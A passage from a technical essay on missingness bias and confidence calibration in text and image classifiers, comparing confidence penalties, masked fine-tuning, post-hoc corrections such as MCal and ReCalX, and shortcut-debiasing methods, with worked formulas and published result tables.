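Errors that cancel out don't add to a model's bias. If the model labels half the positive reviews negative and half the negative ones positive when words are missing, its bias is 0 even though it is guessing.

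A bias above 0 can also be the right behaviour. If 70% of the claims in a dataset are false, a calibrated model that sees neither the claim nor the evidence answers "refuted" every time. Its share of "refuted" answers rises from 70% to 100%, which is a bias of log(1/0.7) = 0.357. Averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers would avoid this problem, because the correct probabilities, averaged over all fragments, equal the label frequencies. The standard measure works best when the classes are about equally common and enough of the input remains to tell them apart.

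### Either fault can occur alone

Three hypothetical models each read 100 reviews with words missing, half of which were positive before the words were removed. On intact reviews, all three models answer "positive" half the time.

| Model | Answers "positive" | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 60% | 95% | 0 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 56% | 56% | 0.368 |
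| C | 90 of 100 | 56% | 95% | 0.368 |

Model A is far too confident but doesn't favour either class. Model B leans heavily towards "positive", but its average confidence matches its accuracy. Model C has both faults. A confidence penalty on degraded inputs could make C behave like B, because it lowers the probability of the favoured label without necessarily changing which label is most probable.

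Something like this may have happened in *UnNatural Language Inference*, where the trained model seems to have given nearly all shuffled sentences the same label.

A single text can't show whether a model leans towards one class when words are missing or is merely overconfident. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the words of a film-review excerpt one by one, starting with those that mattered most to the model's answer. The excerpt was "The beautiful images and solemn words", and the model was 99.1% confident that it was positive. Confidence fell to 71.7% once "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were masked. It then rose as they masked "the" and "and", reaching 94.8% when only "words" was left. The model leans towards positive if it labels nearly all texts masked this heavily as positive, but it is merely overconfident if it labels half of them negative with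 the same confidence.

Counting answers over a whole dataset separates the two. Crothers and colleagues ran the same test on Wikipedia comments, which the models had to classify as toxic or harmless. BERT and RoBERTa did about equally well on intact comments, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But RoBERTa kept its answer throughout the masking on 86% of comments, and BERT on only 9%. About 91% of the dataset's comments are harmless. If the tested sample had a similar mix, BERT must have switched from "harmless" to "toxic" at some point on roughly four comments in five. Removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it offensive, so BERT has a large lean towards "toxic". This count differs from the KL measure because the masking was targeted and BERT may have switched back later.

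### Training the lean away

One remedy is to find out which class a model favours when the input contains no information, then train it to stop. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa. They used it as a classifier by having it fill in a blank. To sort news articles, for example, they add "It is about" and a blank to the article, then compare the probabilities of the words that stand for each topic. Such a model tends to prefer words that were common in the text it first learned from, whatever the article says. The method has three steps:

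1. GPT-4 writes a large set of inputs with no meaning, such as "A message without purpose." and strings of random symbols.
2. BERT estimates how naturally the sentence with the blank follows each input. He and colleagues keep the top 80%, or 800 inputs, which removes most of the random symbols.
3. RoBERTa reads these inputs in small batches, and training pushes its output towards equal probabilities.

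For a batch of N inputs with outputs pᵢ and the average output p̄, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ KL(u ‖ pᵢ) + KL(u ‖ p̄),

where u is the uniform distribution. The first term is the cross-entropy form of the confidence penalty (minus a constant), applied to meaningless inputs. The second depends only on the average, so it penalises a lean that the inputs share. Suppose a model with two labels outputs (0.9, 0.1) for one input and (0.1, 0.9) for another. The first term is 0.511 and the second is 0, because the average is even. If both outputs are (0.9, 0.1), each term is 0.511 and the loss doubles.

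He and colleagues update only the constants that each layer of the network adds to its result. These constants, usually called bias parameters (a term unrelated to missingness bias), make up about 0.1% of the network. Leaving the rest unchanged protects what the model has learned about language. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, accuracy without any labelled examples was 62.7% when training changed only these constants and 53.3% when it changed everything. The average scores over eight datasets were 54.0 and 51.9, respectively.

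The loss has no term for ordinary inputs, so nothing in it stops the model from giving every class the same probability on every text. He et al. prevent this by stopping training early, so the number of training steps controls how strongly the loss changes the model, as the penalty weight does in other methods. When they have no labelled examples, they stop after a single batch of 32 inputs, because performance usually rose during the first batch or first few batches, then fell and became erratic. When they have some labelled examples, they use them to pick a stopping point, and also keep the model from after the first batch in case it works better.

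The table gives average scores on undamaged text across the eight datasets, measured by accuracy for five and F1 for three. "Output correction" is an earlier method that leaves the model unchanged and divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is nearly empty.

| How the model learns the task | No correction | Output correction | Training on meaningless inputs |
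|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 44.3 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Prompt with solved examples | 55.5 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 16 examples per class | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| The same, with solved examples in the prompt | 78.1 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

The largest gain was on tweets, where the score without examples rose from 19.7 to 51.7. Gains were much smaller after fine-tuning, probably because labelled examples already correct most of the bias towards one class. Output correction made the fine-tuned models worse, by 13 points in one case. Training on meaningless inputs for one task lowered scores on other tasks by at most two points and barely changed how well RoBERTa predicts words in ordinary text.

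The results without labelled examples may be slightly too high, because He and colleagues found the one-batch rule by tracking performance on the test data. The experiments also measure how well the model classifies intact text, not text with missing words. A model that gives the classes equal probabilities for "A message without purpose." may still favour one class when someone masks half of a review, because the remaining half is a different kind of input. Equal probabilities are also the wrong target if one class is much more common than the others.

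### Masked text with its original label

Another approach treats the lean towards one class as a result of too little training on heavily masked text. RoBERTa and BERT are pretrained on text with mask symbols, but these usually replace only 12% to 15% of the words, and fine-tuning on intact text adds no more masked examples. A review with half its words masked is therefore little like anything in the model's training data. The obvious remedy is to include masked reviews, with their correct labels, in fine-tuning.

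Hase and colleagues add a damaged copy of every input to each training batch, with the same label as the original, and call this counterfactual training. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. In tasks with a question or claim and a separate document, only the document loses words. On SNLI, this training made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text. It also nearly erased the differences between ways of removing words, such as deleting them or using a mask symbol, which suggests that much of the original problem arose because the form of the damaged text was unfamiliar to the model.

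This training slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. BERT's accuracy fell on five of six datasets and stayed about the same on the sixth, FEVER. The average drop was 0.7 points, and the largest was 1.5 points, on a dataset of questions about medical trials. The differences on individual datasets are within the margin of error.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoided even this loss. In their version, masked fine-tuning, half of each batch stays intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and mask that share of the words. They compared three ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa on 16 datasets:

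- **Intact text only.** The model does well on intact text. When they mask the whole text, it does worse on average than a program that always gives the most common label.
- **Masked text only.** The model handles fully masked text but loses accuracy on intact text, and training often fails.
- **Half and half.** The model does as well as the first on intact text and as well as the second on fully masked text.

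The result for ordinary fine-tuning on fully masked text is another sign of a lean. Such a text contains no information except its length, so the best strategy is to give the most common label. A model that scores below this must be giving many texts a less common one. (In tasks with two texts, Madsen and colleagues masked only the first, so some information remained.)

Masked fine-tuning took up to about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning. It was also unstable for the larger RoBERTa on two of the bAbI datasets, which consist of artificial stories with questions. In the worst case, three of five runs failed. Madsen and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy, while Hase and colleagues saw a small one. The extra training may explain the difference, since Hase and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same ten passes in most of their experiments.

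### Why this target opposes the confidence penalty

When "brilliant" is removed from a review, the confidence penalty pushes the output towards 50% for each label, while training with the original label pushes it towards "positive". For a single review, the two conflict, and training with the original label seems likely to cause the overconfidence that the penalty is meant to reduce.

Over a whole dataset, the conflict is smaller. Suppose that random masking turns 60 positive and 40 negative reviews into the same fragment, "a film". If the model gives "positive" the probability p for this fragment, its average loss is

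−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.6. That is the share of positive reviews behind the fragment, so a model that minimises this loss is calibrated. Training with original labels teaches it to be confident when the remaining words justify it and unsure when they don't.

Adding a confidence penalty in the cross-entropy form, λH(u, p), moves the minimum to

p = (0.6 + λ/2)/(1 + λ).

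The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.59 with λ = 0.1 and 0.55 with λ = 1. If training on the labels has already corrected the model's confidence on inputs with this kind of damage, any penalty makes it underconfident on them.

In practice, training on masked texts may not fully correct a model's confidence. A large network can memorise which review a fragment came from, and the networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident even on ordinary inputs, where they had all the labels they needed. Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues judged their models by how many masked texts they classified correctly, so it is unclear whether the models' confidence on those texts matched their accuracy.

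The calculation also assumes that inputs are damaged in similar ways in use and in training. Fragments from input reduction are especially risky to train on because they can reveal the first model's answer.

Hase and colleagues searched each text for the words whose removal lowered a model's confidence the most. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing these words lowered an ordinary BERT's confidence by 56 points on average. After counterfactual training, the drop was 32 points. Zhan and colleagues would consider this worse, since they designed their contrastive training to make confidence drop more when important words are missing. But part of the original drop came from the strangeness of the input, and counterfactual training removes that part.

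The right target depends on what the system should do with a damaged text. The original label is the better target if the system has to give its best guess from whatever is left, as with a scanned letter that has some illegible words. It is also better for importance scores based on removing words, which depend on the model behaving sensibly on the remaining text. The confidence penalty suits a system that should send damaged texts to a person. It also works when the original label no longer makes sense, for example when the damage has made a claim incoherent.

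### Correcting the outputs of a finished model

Sometimes retraining is too expensive, or the model belongs to another company. If the model's raw scores are available, one can correct them instead. Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, takes the list of logits z, one for each of m labels, and computes new ones:

z′ = Wz + b.

Here W is an m × m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. A task with four labels has only 20 numbers to fit, which takes a few seconds. The loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

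Suppose a model reads a damaged brain scan and gives "healthy" a logit of 2.0 and "tumour" a logit of 1.0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the model leans towards "healthy" on such scans, b might subtract 1.5 from the "healthy" logit. The logits are now 0.5 and 1.0, so the model answers "tumour" with 62% confidence. Temperature scaling can't change the answer. Dividing the original logits by 2 gives 1.0 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence to 62%, but the answer is still "healthy". Since every answer stays the same, missingness bias as defined above doesn't change.

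How far a model leans towards one class depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate W and b for each removal rate, in steps of a tenth for text and a sixteenth for images. The target is the same model's answer to the intact input, so fitting requires no labels, but it also preserves the model's errors. A corrected confidence of 90% therefore estimates the chance that the model would have given this answer to the intact input. If a two-label model is right 84% of the time on intact inputs, and its errors are unrelated to the damage, the probability that the answer is correct is only 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 77%.

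Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, tables of patient data, and two sets of medical exam questions, which they gave to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with fine-tuning the whole model on inputs in which each part had a one-half chance of being removed. Fine-tuning left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027 for images, about 0.006 for tables, and 0.15 and 0.17 for the exam questions. With two equally common labels, the bias on the exam questions would mean a shift from 50/50 to about 78/22. MCal often left less bias than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did best of all the methods on brain scans.

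The comparison gives MCal an advantage because it uses a different correction for each removal rate, while the retrained model has to handle every rate with the same weights. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted a single correction for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. Longer training also raised some results on tabular data and lowered others.

A model can have a bias of 0 and still give wrong answers, for example if random scans are moved from "healthy" to "tumour" until the shares match. Sridhar and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on brain scans, one set of exam questions and one set of patient records. The corrected models were at least about as accurate as the originals at every removal rate. This supports their view that the lean towards one class is often a superficial fault, because the model's scores still contain useful information about the damaged input. A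 simple adjustment of the scores can recover some of that information, but it can't restore information that the network failed to extract from the input.

### Correcting confidence for each level of damage

MCal addresses a model's lean towards one class, although it is called a calibration method. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) address confidence in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. Their method, ReCalX, is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each level of damage. They take 200 labelled examples, damage each one ten times per level, and choose the temperature for each level that makes the correct labels most probable.

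Their measure of calibration error again uses the KL divergence, this time to compare the model's whole output with the actual frequencies of the labels. It is 0 for a calibrated model. The table shows the error at the level of damage where it was largest. The first two models classify photographs, in which the experimenters set some pixels to zero. The other two predict credit outcomes from tabular data, in which the experimenters replaced some values with averages.

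| Model | No correction | One temperature, fitted on intact inputs | One temperature per level of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (photographs) | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer (photographs) | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple network (credit data) | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| ResNet (credit data) | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error in 9 of the 16 cases that Decker and colleagues report. This can happen when a model is slightly underconfident on intact inputs. The best temperature for those inputs is then below 1, which raises confidence on all inputs, including damaged ones, where the model is already overconfident. Using a separate temperature for each level of damage reduced the largest error in all 16 cases, usually by more than 80%.

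These tests used images and tables, so they don't show how well the method works for text. Temperatures are also limited in how far they can correct for a lean towards one class, because with two labels, no temperature can bring confidence below 50%. If a model leans so heavily that only 40% of its answers are correct at some level of damage, it remains overconfident by at least 10 percentage points. An affine map like MCal's, fitted to the correct labels at each removal rate, could instead correct both the lean and the overconfidence, since temperature scaling is the special case in which W only rescales the logits and b is zero. Fitting this map would require more labelled examples.

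### Can answers to ordinary inputs change?

Retraining the model can change its answers to intact text, for better or worse. Temperature scaling can change the confidence of those answers but not the answers themselves, because dividing all the logits by the same number keeps them in the same order.

An affine map can change which label ranks highest. If a model gives an intact scan of a healthy patient logits of 2.0 for "healthy" and 1.0 for "tumour", a map that subtracts 1.5 from the "healthy" logit changes the correct answer to "tumour". In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, accuracy on intact inputs did not fall, even with a single map for all removal rates. But accuracy can stay level if the map corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, and the changed answers matter to anyone who has already checked the original model's decisions.

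Confidence on intact inputs is a bigger concern. Sridhar and colleagues' set of maps includes one for a removal rate of zero, whose training target is the model's own answer to the same input. The easiest way to reduce the loss for this map is to multiply all the logits by a large number. Multiplying by 5, for example, turns logits of 1 and 0 into 5 and 0, which raises confidence from 73% to 99%. The answer stays the same, but the model loses any calibration it had. The simple solution is to skip the correction when nothing is missing.

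That requires knowing when nothing is missing. The removal rate is known exactly when an explanation tool such as LIME removes the words, or when a form has blank fields. But when a sentence loses words in transmission, there may be no record of the loss, and what remains, such as "a film", can look intact. If the system guesses wrong, it will either apply a correction to an intact text or leave a damaged one uncorrected. Masked fine-tuning avoids this problem because one set of weights handles every removal rate. However, the model learns from visible mask symbols, so it is unclear whether the training helps when nothing marks the missing words.

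## What does the penalty cost on ordinary inputs?

Feng and colleagues' models classified intact text about as accurately after training with the entropy penalty as before. But a penalty can change confidence and calibration on ordinary inputs without changing accuracy. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and 99% confident is overconfident by 9 points. If its confidence falls to 90% and its answers stay the same, it becomes perfectly calibrated. If its confidence falls to 75%, it is underconfident by 15 points, so its calibration is worse than before. A fact-checking service that publishes only verdicts above 80% confidence would then send all of this model's verdicts to an editor, although 90% of them are right.

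### Why there should be a cost

Some texts can be both ordinary inputs and fragments. "A film" might be everything a reviewer typed, or it might be what remains of "a brilliant film". Suppose such a text occurs with frequency *a* as an ordinary input, where its labels have the distribution q, and with frequency *b* among the penalised inputs. With the cross-entropy form of the penalty, the part of the loss that depends on the output p for this text is

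−a Σ q(y) log p(y) − λb Σ u(y) log p(y),

where u is again the uniform distribution. Each sum is a cross-entropy with its own target, so together they act like a single cross-entropy whose target is a mixture of q and u. The loss is smallest when the output equals that mixture:

p = (a q + λb u)/(a + λb).

Suppose a text appears equally often as an ordinary input and as an input with important words missing (a = b = 1), with λ = 0.5 and two labels whose true probabilities are q = (0.9, 0.1). The optimal confidence in the likelier label is then (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.5 = 0.767. The model still picks the label that is right 90% of the time, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence is 13 points too low, which raises the calibration error on this text from 0 to 0.133. Mixing in the uniform distribution never changes the order of the labels, so overlap alone can't reduce an ideal model's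 accuracy.

The result depends only on the ratio λb/a, so a rare overlap with a large weight does as much damage as a common one with a small weight:

| Penalised copies per ordinary copy (b/a) | Confidence with λ = 0.05 | Confidence with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.567 |

The entropy form has no such simple solution, but solving the worked example numerically gives a confidence of 0.790, close to the 0.767 above.

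*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the same formula for classifiers that learn to be undecided about inputs from outside the ordinary data. This training method, outlier exposure, comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). In the 2022 paper's version of the formula, the weight on q is the probability that an input is ordinary, which is two-thirds in the example.

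If a text never occurs among the penalised inputs, b is 0 and the best output is q, so the penalty doesn't change what a sufficiently flexible model outputs for that text. But real networks use the same parameters for every input, so one that learns to be less confident on short texts may also become less confident on short reviews that lost no words.

Sharing parameters can help accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as hurt it. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on small photographs and penalised their confidence on foreign photographs, taken from another collection. Accuracy went from 95.16% to 95.06% with ten classes and from 77.16% to 77.19% with a hundred. When they gave the network an extra output for recognising foreign photographs, which has no direct effect on the class probabilities, accuracy rose slightly to 95.28% and 77.35%. Learning to recognise foreign photographs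 therefore seems to have improved the features that the classifier used. Fine-tuning a finished classifier to give lower raw scores on foreign photographs reduced accuracy to 94.13% and 73.47%. These experiments measured accuracy and the detection of foreign photographs, not calibration.

### Penalising reduced claims

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi measured accuracy and calibration on ordinary claims. They trained RoBERTa with each form of the penalty, applying it either to intact claims or to the fragments left by input reduction. Each cell below shows accuracy in percent, then expected calibration error (ECE) multiplied by 100.

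| Training | CovidFact | FEVER | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7 / 15.2 | 96.2 / 2.4 | 94.2 / 4.0 |
| No penalty, then temperature scaling | 82.7 / 14.0 | 96.2 / 2.0 | 94.2 / 3.5 |
| Intact claims: minimise H(u, p) | 84.7 / 9.8 | 96.2 / 1.8 | 94.1 / 1.9 |
| Intact claims: maximise H(p) | 82.9 / 7.3 | 96.2 / 1.5 | 94.0 / 2.6 |
| Intact claims: Jeffreys form | 84.2 / 6.6 | 96.2 / 2.0 | 94.0 / 1.7 |
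| Reduced claims: minimise H(u, p) | 82.2 / 7.4 | 96.3 / 1.9 | 94.0 / 4.2 |
| Reduced claims: maximise H(p) | 82.2 / 13.5 | 96.0 / 2.1 | 94.2 / 4.1 |
| Reduced claims: Jeffreys form | 83.7 / 10.6 | 96.2 / 2.1 | 94.0 / 4.1 |

The penalty barely lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Applying the entropy form to reduced claims lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CovidFact and 0.2 on FEVER, and didn't change it on VitaminC. CovidFact has 404 test claims, so the half-point drop is two claims and may be luck. The two-point gain from penalising intact CovidFact claims with H(u, p) is only eight claims, and it may be luck too.

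With the entropy form, penalising reduced claims gave an ECE of 13.5, 2.1 and 4.1 on the three datasets, compared with 15.2, 2.4 and 4.0 for a model without any penalty. Calibration therefore improved on two datasets and worsened by 0.1 on the third. Applying the same penalty to intact claims gave a lower ECE on all three, at 7.3, 1.5 and 2.6. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's statement that training with reduced examples "comes with the cost of miscalibration" is true when compared with penalising intact claims.

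The other forms of the penalty gave similar results. Across three forms and three datasets, penalising reduced claims led to a higher ECE than penalising intact claims in eight of nine cases. Compared with no penalty, penalising reduced claims lowered ECE in six cases and raised it by at most 0.2 in the other three. The large gap on VitaminC may also be due to the weight of the entropy penalty there, which was 0.3 for intact claims and 0.05 for reduced ones.

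On CovidFact, the model trained with the penalty on reduced claims was still overconfident on ordinary ones. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi could lower its ECE from 13.5 to 12.4 with a temperature of 1.2, which reduces confidence. If overlap were the main problem, the penalty should have made the model underconfident instead. The penalty therefore did no visible harm to ordinary claims, but it left most of the original overconfidence in place, whereas the same penalty on intact claims removed about half of the error.

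Temperature scaling did surprisingly little on CovidFact, even for the model without a penalty, whose ECE fell only from 15.2 to 14.0. The same development set of 419 claims was used to fit the temperature and to decide when to stop training, so the model may have looked better on those claims than on new ones.

FEVER and VitaminC leave less room for improvement. Most predictions on these datasets have a confidence above 95%, and in that range all the models were slightly underconfident, including the one without a penalty.

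Penalising reduced claims worsened calibration, but it also lengthened the fragments that input reduction leaves behind, from 4.1 tokens to between 6.5 and 7.0 on FEVER and from 2.4 to about 4 on VitaminC. Penalising intact claims didn't lengthen the fragments, and on CovidFact it lowered the share that kept the key word from 49.5% to between 38% and 44%, depending on the form of the penalty. A model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary claims and still answer two-token claims confidently. A developer who wants good calibration and less confidence on fragments could penalise intact and reduced claims together, but the experiments didn't test this.

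### Penalising inputs that are further away

The formula suggests that penalising only inputs too strange to be mistaken for ordinary ones would avoid making the model worse on ordinary inputs. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this with BERT. They created the strange inputs by shifting the numbers that represent a text, not by deleting words. They shifted these numbers in the direction that most increases the loss, and maximised the entropy of the output at the shifted point.

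They combined this penalty with a second term that trains the model on mixed texts, made by moving one training text's representation slightly towards another's and mixing their labels 9 to 1. The entropy penalty used a shift ten times larger.

They also trained models with one term at a time, so we can see what the entropy penalty did by itself. The table shows results on 20 Newsgroups, both with all 20 categories and with only the first 15. ECE is again multiplied by 100.

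| Training | Accuracy, 15 categories (%) | ECE, 15 categories | Accuracy, 20 categories (%) | ECE, 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.42 | 9.24 | 84.55 | 11.61 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 87.42 | 4.42 | 84.55 | 8.17 |
| Entropy penalty on ordinary texts | 87.67 | 7.16 | 84.83 | 6.10 |
| Entropy penalty on shifted texts | 86.48 | 6.51 | 83.90 | 7.98 |
| Mixed texts | 87.93 | 4.48 | 85.12 | 6.76 |
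| Mixed texts and entropy penalty on shifted texts | 87.44 | 3.69 | 84.53 | 4.43 |

Applying the entropy penalty to shifted texts improved calibration by roughly 30% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1 point. Adding it to the mixed texts also lowered ECE, with an accuracy loss of about half a point. The mixed texts offset the penalty's accuracy loss, so the full method appears to leave accuracy intact. Across all six datasets in the study, the full method cut ECE by more than half, to between 3.0 and 4.4, while accuracy changed by at most 0.35 points in either direction.

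Someone who cares only about ordinary inputs has little reason to add the entropy penalty. With a larger shift for mixing, using mixed texts alone gave an accuracy of 88.73% and an ECE of 2.77 on the 15 categories, both better than the full method. The penalty does help the model detect foreign texts. When Kong and colleagues trained on all 20 categories and used film reviews as the foreign texts, removing the penalty lowered the model's detection score from 63.9 to 43.9.

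They also varied the size of the shift, which gave the most direct evidence that overlap matters. When the shift was too small, the penalised points lay too close to real texts, the model became underconfident, and ECE rose sharply. When it was too large, the model got worse at detecting foreign texts.

A method for images moves the penalised inputs even further from ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Unlearning*, Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) change each training picture in the direction that raises the loss, with a step about ten times larger than researchers normally use to fool a classifier. They then train the model to maximise the entropy of its output on the changed pictures, which no longer resemble the originals. They added this penalty to four ways of training a classifier on each of six datasets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose in 22 of the 24 cases, typically by one to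 three points, and the gains were largest when there were few training pictures.

Their explanation is that a network trained on few examples learns accidental patterns, such as background noise that appears with a label. A large step exaggerates these patterns, and penalising confidence in the exaggerated picture makes the network drop them. To test this, they built an artificial dataset of 20 examples with one feature that predicts the label and eight that are noise. A simple linear classifier reached about 70% accuracy with ordinary training and 100% after further training with the penalty and a large step.

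With a very small step, the penalty made the classifier rely on noise even more than before. The altered examples still contained much of the real feature, so the penalty trained the classifier to ignore that feature. This is the same overlap problem, but the outcome is worse than in the formula. The classifier has only one weight for the real feature, so shrinking it also affects answers to ordinary inputs. Similarly, on a set of 2,000 real pictures, the method worked only when the step was large enough to make the altered pictures look unlike the originals.

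Setlur and colleagues measured accuracy on the pictures but not ECE, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. They did test predicted uncertainty on five datasets where the answer is a number, such as a house price. The penalty improved the average log-probability of the correct answers on four of these datasets and worsened it on one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to deleted words. A shift in a list of numbers can be made larger or smaller, but the deletion of a word can't be adjusted that way. Fragments from input reduction also have to preserve the model's answer, so the network may still represent them much like the original text, even if they look strange to people. Random deletions and shuffled words don't have to preserve the answer, so they are more likely to produce inputs that the network can distinguish from ordinary ones.

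### Is there less left for temperature scaling to correct?

So far, we have counted a lower ECE as a benefit of the penalty. Temperature scaling can also lower ECE, with almost no drawbacks, so it is better to compare penalised and unpenalised models after scaling both.

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison for three methods that discourage confidence on ordinary inputs: label smoothing, an L1 penalty on large raw scores, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. They trained image classifiers on three datasets and a small text classifier on 20 Newsgroups. The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling.

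| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | L1 norm | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

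Ordinary training was the worst in every row before temperature scaling, but afterward it was the best on all three image datasets and second to the L1 norm on 20 Newsgroups. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) similarly found that an ordinary model matched or beat label smoothing on CIFAR-10 once both had a fitted temperature.

Wang and colleagues explain this as a loss of information. A penalty brings average confidence down to average accuracy, but it also makes the model's confidence in easy and hard examples more alike. Suppose half of a dataset is easy and a model gets 95% of it right, while it gets 65% of the hard half right. These invented figures show how a penalty can help at first and then get in the way:

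| | Accuracy (%) | Confidence, ordinary training (%) | The same with a temperature of 3 (%) | Confidence, trained with a penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95 | 99.99 | 95 | 88 |
| Hard half | 65 | 86.5 | 65 | 72 |
| ECE × 100 | | 13 | 0 | 7 |

The penalised model has the lower ECE at first, and its average confidence of 80% equals its average accuracy. But it is underconfident on the easy half and overconfident on the hard half. Temperature scaling raises or lowers confidence in both halves at once, so it can't get the ECE much below 7. *Selective Learning* (2024) warns that strong penalties can likewise leave a model underconfident on easy examples.

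The penalties also sometimes reduce accuracy a lot. On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss lowered ECE from 20.8 to 3.8, but accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. Wang and colleagues had chosen the strength of each method by its ECE on the test data, without considering accuracy. Label smoothing and the L1 norm changed accuracy much less, with results ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.8.

All of these methods act on ordinary inputs, so the findings don't automatically apply to a penalty on degraded ones. There is no direct reason for that penalty to make easy and hard ordinary texts more alike. The limited evidence comes from Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's CovidFact models. After temperature scaling, the model trained with an entropy penalty on reduced claims had an ECE of 12.4, compared with 14.0 for the model trained without it, so the penalised model was still slightly better calibrated.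 This result comes from one dataset with 404 test claims, on which temperature scaling worked badly for both models.

Some calibration during training is still useful when temperature scaling is applied afterwards. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) adds a penalty when a model gives very different outputs for two inputs that it represents similarly. This evens out errors that differ between neighbours, which a single temperature can't do. The penalty can't remove overconfidence that all inputs share, so temperature scaling is still needed for that. The paper scores each model by the probability it gave to the correct label, a measure that both wrong answers and bad calibration make worse. After temperature scaling, the method had the best score in seven of eight tests on images and tables, ahead of label smoothing, focal loss and four other training methods.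 On text, the gains were smaller and other methods did better.

### Penalising shortcuts in ordinary text

Some penalties are designed to lower a model's confidence on ordinary inputs, specifically intact training texts that contain a shortcut. A shortcut is a superficial clue to the label, such as the word "not" in a hypothesis that contradicts its premise. Stopping a model from relying on shortcuts tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the test data usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

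Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, try to keep this cost down with a method called confidence regularisation:

1. Train a weak model that sees only the shortcut, for instance the hypothesis without the premise. The probability it gives to the correct label of a text is β.
2. Train an ordinary BERT, the teacher, on the full texts.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities for that text to the power 1 − β, and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
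4. Train a second BERT to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If the teacher outputs (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), the new target has a confidence of 0.85 when β is 0.3 and 0.50 when β is 0.8. Step 3 is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/(1 − β), chosen separately for each text. The step keeps the teacher's answer as long as β is below 1, so the second BERT can still learn the right label from a text with a strong shortcut.

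Two earlier methods reduce what the main model learns from such texts. *Product-of-experts* multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of the weak model during training. If the weak model already solves an example, the main model learns little from it. *Learned-mixin* is a variant in which training also determines how much the weak model contributes to each prediction.

The next table compares them with Utama and colleagues' method. Each cell gives percent accuracy on ordinary data, then on data where the shortcut fails. In the first column of results, the shortcut is that a hypothesis made up of the premise's words usually follows from the premise. This fails for pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which make up a test set called HANS.

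| Method | MNLI / HANS (shared words) | MNLI / hard MNLI (hypothesis alone) | FEVER / rebalanced FEVER (claim alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3 / 61.1 | 84.3 / 76.8 | 85.8 / 57.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 / 64.9 | 80.5 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 60.4 |
| Product-of-experts | 82.8 / 69.2 | 83.5 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 61.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 / 69.1 | 84.6 / 78.3 | 86.4 / 60.5 |

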